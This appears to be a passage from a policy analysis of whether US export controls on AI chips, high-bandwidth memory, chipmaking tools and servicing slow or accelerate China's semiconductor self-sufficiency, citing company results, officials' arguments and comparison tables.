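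Measured by value, China's dependence is greater. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) cites a report that American companies supplied about 94% of the world's AI chips in the first half of 2026 and Chinese companies 6%. China accounts for 20 to 30% of world demand, so even if Chinese companies sold all their chips at home, they would meet only 20 to 30% of domestic demand.

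Chinese chip companies are nevertheless selling more than ever. SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 90.8% of it from China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*). The AI boom explains part of this growth. SMIC's co-chief executive expects a severe worldwide shortage of capacity from 2027 until at least the middle of 2028, which would fill SMIC's factories with or without controls. CXMT's revenue rose sevenfold in a year to 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), largely because memory prices rose and it made more chips.

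The results of the GPU designers Moore Threads and MetaX are better evidence that the controls help Chinese companies, because their products compete directly with Nvidia's. In the same quarter, Moore Threads' revenue was about 19 times that of a year earlier and MetaX's was nearly five times, though each company's revenue was still only about $230 million.

Chinese toolmakers are also growing. Their share of the Chinese market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, according to the House committee, and to 23% in 2025, according to 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. The two sources may count differently. Domestic tools made up 35% of the machines installed in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier. Their share by value is lower partly because lithography machines are expensive and mostly foreign.

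Nine of the ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue by 14 to 49% in the first half of 2026, but most did not become more profitable, because they undercut each other to win orders that used to go to foreign companies (Hsiao, 2026, *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*). Late deliveries of components could also delay their record orders (Li, 2026, *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*).

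Foreign toolmakers still sell far more. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA earned about $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*. Applied Materials' finance chief estimated that American restrictions had closed about 10% of the Chinese market to the company in 2024 and more than 20% in 2025.

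### The case that controls speed it up

Chipmaking tools improve mainly through use in factories, but a factory that can buy a proven foreign tool has little reason to accept lower yields while it helps a Chinese supplier improve. Export controls block that purchase, so the factory has to work with the Chinese supplier. Reuters reported that Naura recently got its etching tools working on SMIC's 14 nm line and was testing them on SMIC's 7 nm line by the end of 2025.

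ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would lead China to develop its own machines faster, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. But he also conceded that limiting immersion machines "might slow down China". Both could be true, because a ban could reduce the number of advanced chips China makes while giving Chinese lithography companies more customers.

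Huang makes the same argument about chips. He said in 2025 that the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support to accelerate their development" (SHINE's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*). In an interview recorded weeks before he resigned in November 2026, he called the restrictions a mistake that would be "hard to unwind" (Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has also argued that selling chips to China discourages Chinese competitors.

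Dassen and Huang both had sales in China to protect. China accounted for 23% of ASML's system sales in the third quarter of 2026, and Huang valued the Chinese AI chip market at $50 billion. The argument may still be right, and the former Naura employee's account supports it from the Chinese side.

Chinese analysts quoted in state media agree that the controls have failed, but not all of them say the controls sped up self-sufficiency. Ma Jihua, a technology analyst, acknowledges in Global Times' *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* that the controls have limited the flow of some advanced equipment in the short term. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Beijing industry institute, calls domestic substitution "an unstoppable trend" whether Washington tightens its controls or eases them. If he is right, the controls make little difference to China's determination to become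 self-sufficient, as many supporters of the controls also believe.

### The case that controls slow it down

The House committee argues that controls cannot make China try much harder, because the state already treats domestic toolmaking as a priority. It suggests Chinese toolmakers may already have as much money as they can usefully spend. In that case, a new control would deny Chinese factories foreign tools without increasing the effort to replace them.

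The argument holds up better for funding than for customers. In 2016 the Big Fund could pay for a new etching tool, but it did not make SMIC use it. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose by less than 3 percentage points a year between 2020 and 2023 and by more than 4 points a year between 2023 and 2025, as controls and official pressure made factories more willing to buy from them. Some of the increase must also come from better products.

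Supporters of the controls point to the advanced chips China has made with foreign machines. Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of DUV lithography machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). These sales added to the equipment that Chinese factories can use to make Huawei's AI chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, also doubts that continued sales would preserve ASML's position, because he expects Beijing to use the machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market.

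The compute China has lost to export controls is easier to see. DeepSeek wanted 200,000 Huawei chips and had reportedly received 16,000 by August 2026 (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Beijing's decision to let in some H200s suggests its officials also thought domestic supply was falling short.

People who hold this view also have interests at stake. Moolenaar sponsors the MATCH Act, and FDD Action, an advocacy group that calls DUV lithography China's "most controllable choke point", supports the bill. But Chinese laboratories themselves complain about a shortage of compute, so the evidence for it does not depend on these supporters.

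### Chips, memory, tools and servicing

Much of the disagreement comes from treating the controls as one policy. A ban on each type of good helps some Chinese companies and hurts others:

| Target of the ban | Chinese companies that lose | Chinese companies that may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | AI laboratories, at once | AI chip designers |
| High-bandwidth memory | AI chip designers and laboratories | Memory makers |
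| Chipmaking tools | Chip factories, over several years | Toolmakers |
| Servicing and parts | Chip factories, perhaps within 18 months | Parts makers and repair firms |

Selling finished chips to China gives its AI labs compute and could take customers from Huawei. Huawei currently loses few sales this way because it cannot make enough chips to fill its orders. The greater harm to Huawei would be in software, because a lab with enough Nvidia chips has less reason to rewrite its code for Huawei's chips and report their faults. Lost sales would matter more once Huawei could meet demand.

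Beijing can also protect Huawei on its own, as it did by limiting purchases of Nvidia's H20 and H200. While those limits remain, an American ban on the H200 adds little protection. But Beijing might never have imposed the limits if the United States had not first shown Chinese companies that it could cut off their supply. Huang's figure of 95% suggests that China tolerated heavy dependence on Nvidia before the controls.

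The ban on chips protects Huawei, but the ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) hurts it, because with Korean HBM it could build more of its best chips using dies from SMIC. The HBM ban also gives CXMT a captive customer, but CXMT has not switched to HBM quickly because ordinary memory earns it more money. So far the HBM ban has slowed China's production of AI chips more clearly than it has sped up production of Chinese HBM.

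Selling tools has the opposite effect from selling chips. A foreign etching machine strengthens China's chip industry by helping SMIC make more Ascend dies, but the Chinese toolmaker Naura loses an order. How soon a ban on tool sales would help China therefore depends on how good the Chinese substitutes are. Chinese factories can often switch to domestic etching tools, but they may have to wait until the 2030s for a domestic lithography machine good enough for 7 nm chips, and they would lose output in the meantime.

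A ban on servicing chipmaking machines would reduce output soonest, if it worked. Without ASML's maintenance, yields in Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+. Chinese companies have already replaced some foreign support. After the 2023 restrictions stopped Lam Research from servicing some of its machines, Naura developed replacements for the parts that hold the wafers in place, according to a Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah. But a worn wafer holder is much easier to replace than a Zeiss lens in an ASML scanner, so Naura's success is little evidence that Chinese companies could maintain those scanners themselves.

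### What can stand in for the missing comparison

Nobody can observe a China that faced no controls. The nearest substitute is to compare technologies that foreign governments restricted at different times:

| Technology | First major restriction | Chinese position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 2019 | A prototype that has made no working chips |
| Advanced logic chips for Huawei | 2020 | SMIC makes 7 nm-class chips in volume |
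| Etching and deposition tools | 2022 | Domestic suppliers met more than 40% of demand in 2025 |
| Inspection and measuring tools | 2022 | Domestic share of 25%, up 10 points since 2022 |
| Immersion DUV lithography | 2023, for the best models | First domestic machines in testing |
| High-bandwidth memory | 2024 | Limited production with low yields |
| Photoresist for immersion machines | Factories can still buy it from Japan | Domestic share below 1% |

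China's progress in replacing restricted technology evidently depends more on how hard the technology is to build than on how long ago it was restricted. China has had the longest time to replace EUV machines but is furthest from doing so, because they are the hardest to build.

Photoresist sales support the argument that controls speed up the adoption of domestic products. Nata's immersion resist had already passed a customer's tests, but the company sold only a little over 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) of it in 2024, according to ECNS's *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency* (2026). Chinese factories could still buy Japanese resist and saw little reason to change. Resist is also hard to make consistently, so the lack of a ban may not be the only cause of the low sales.

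Huawei replaced TSMC with SMIC in three years, the fastest substitution in the table. SMIC could do it because it had foreign machines. This suggests that a ban speeds up substitution most when companies can still buy the equipment to make the banned product. If so, banning chips while leaving tools on sale would be the worst combination for keeping China dependent.

China's ability to replace foreign chips with its own is limited when export controls also cover chipmaking tools. YMTC, the country's largest flash memory maker, aims for 70% domestic equipment but still needs foreign tools for its most advanced products (Li, 2026, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*).

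Isolation alone does not produce self-sufficiency. Russia lost its foreign chips and chipmaking machines at the same time, and more than four years later it still has no factory that could replace TSMC as its supplier.

Russia is a poor guide to how much effect export controls have in a country with money and customers. It started further behind than China, and its planned chip corporation would invest only about an eighth of what China's Big Fund has raised.

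### What would change each side's mind

If Dassen is right, passing the MATCH Act should lead Chinese factories to start using domestic scanners for volume production sooner. He would have reason to reconsider if, four or five years after it passed, SMIC still used those scanners only for tests and older chips and its advanced output had stopped growing. The 50% rule makes this harder to test because it pushes factories towards domestic tools with or without the act.

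If Huang is right, selling Nvidia chips freely would slow Huawei down. Huawei's customers would cancel orders or stop adapting their software to its chips once they could buy all the H200s they wanted. If they kept ordering and adapting because they feared another ban, the sales would have given China compute without weakening Huawei. Beijing has so far prevented a test of this by limiting imports.

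People who think the controls slow China down would have to reconsider if SMIC made 7 nm chips in volume on Chinese scanners by about 2030, two years before the earliest date in the AI Futures Project's forecast. A servicing ban would test their view sooner. If China's advanced factories kept their yields for two years without foreign engineers or parts, the most powerful control still available would have failed.

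The first useful evidence should come from Huawei in 2027, once it has used up its stockpile of foreign memory. If its output of AI chips keeps growing with Chinese HBM, the ban on memory will have delayed China by only two or three years. If output falls, or grows only with smuggled Korean HBM, the protected market will not have produced a substitute in time.
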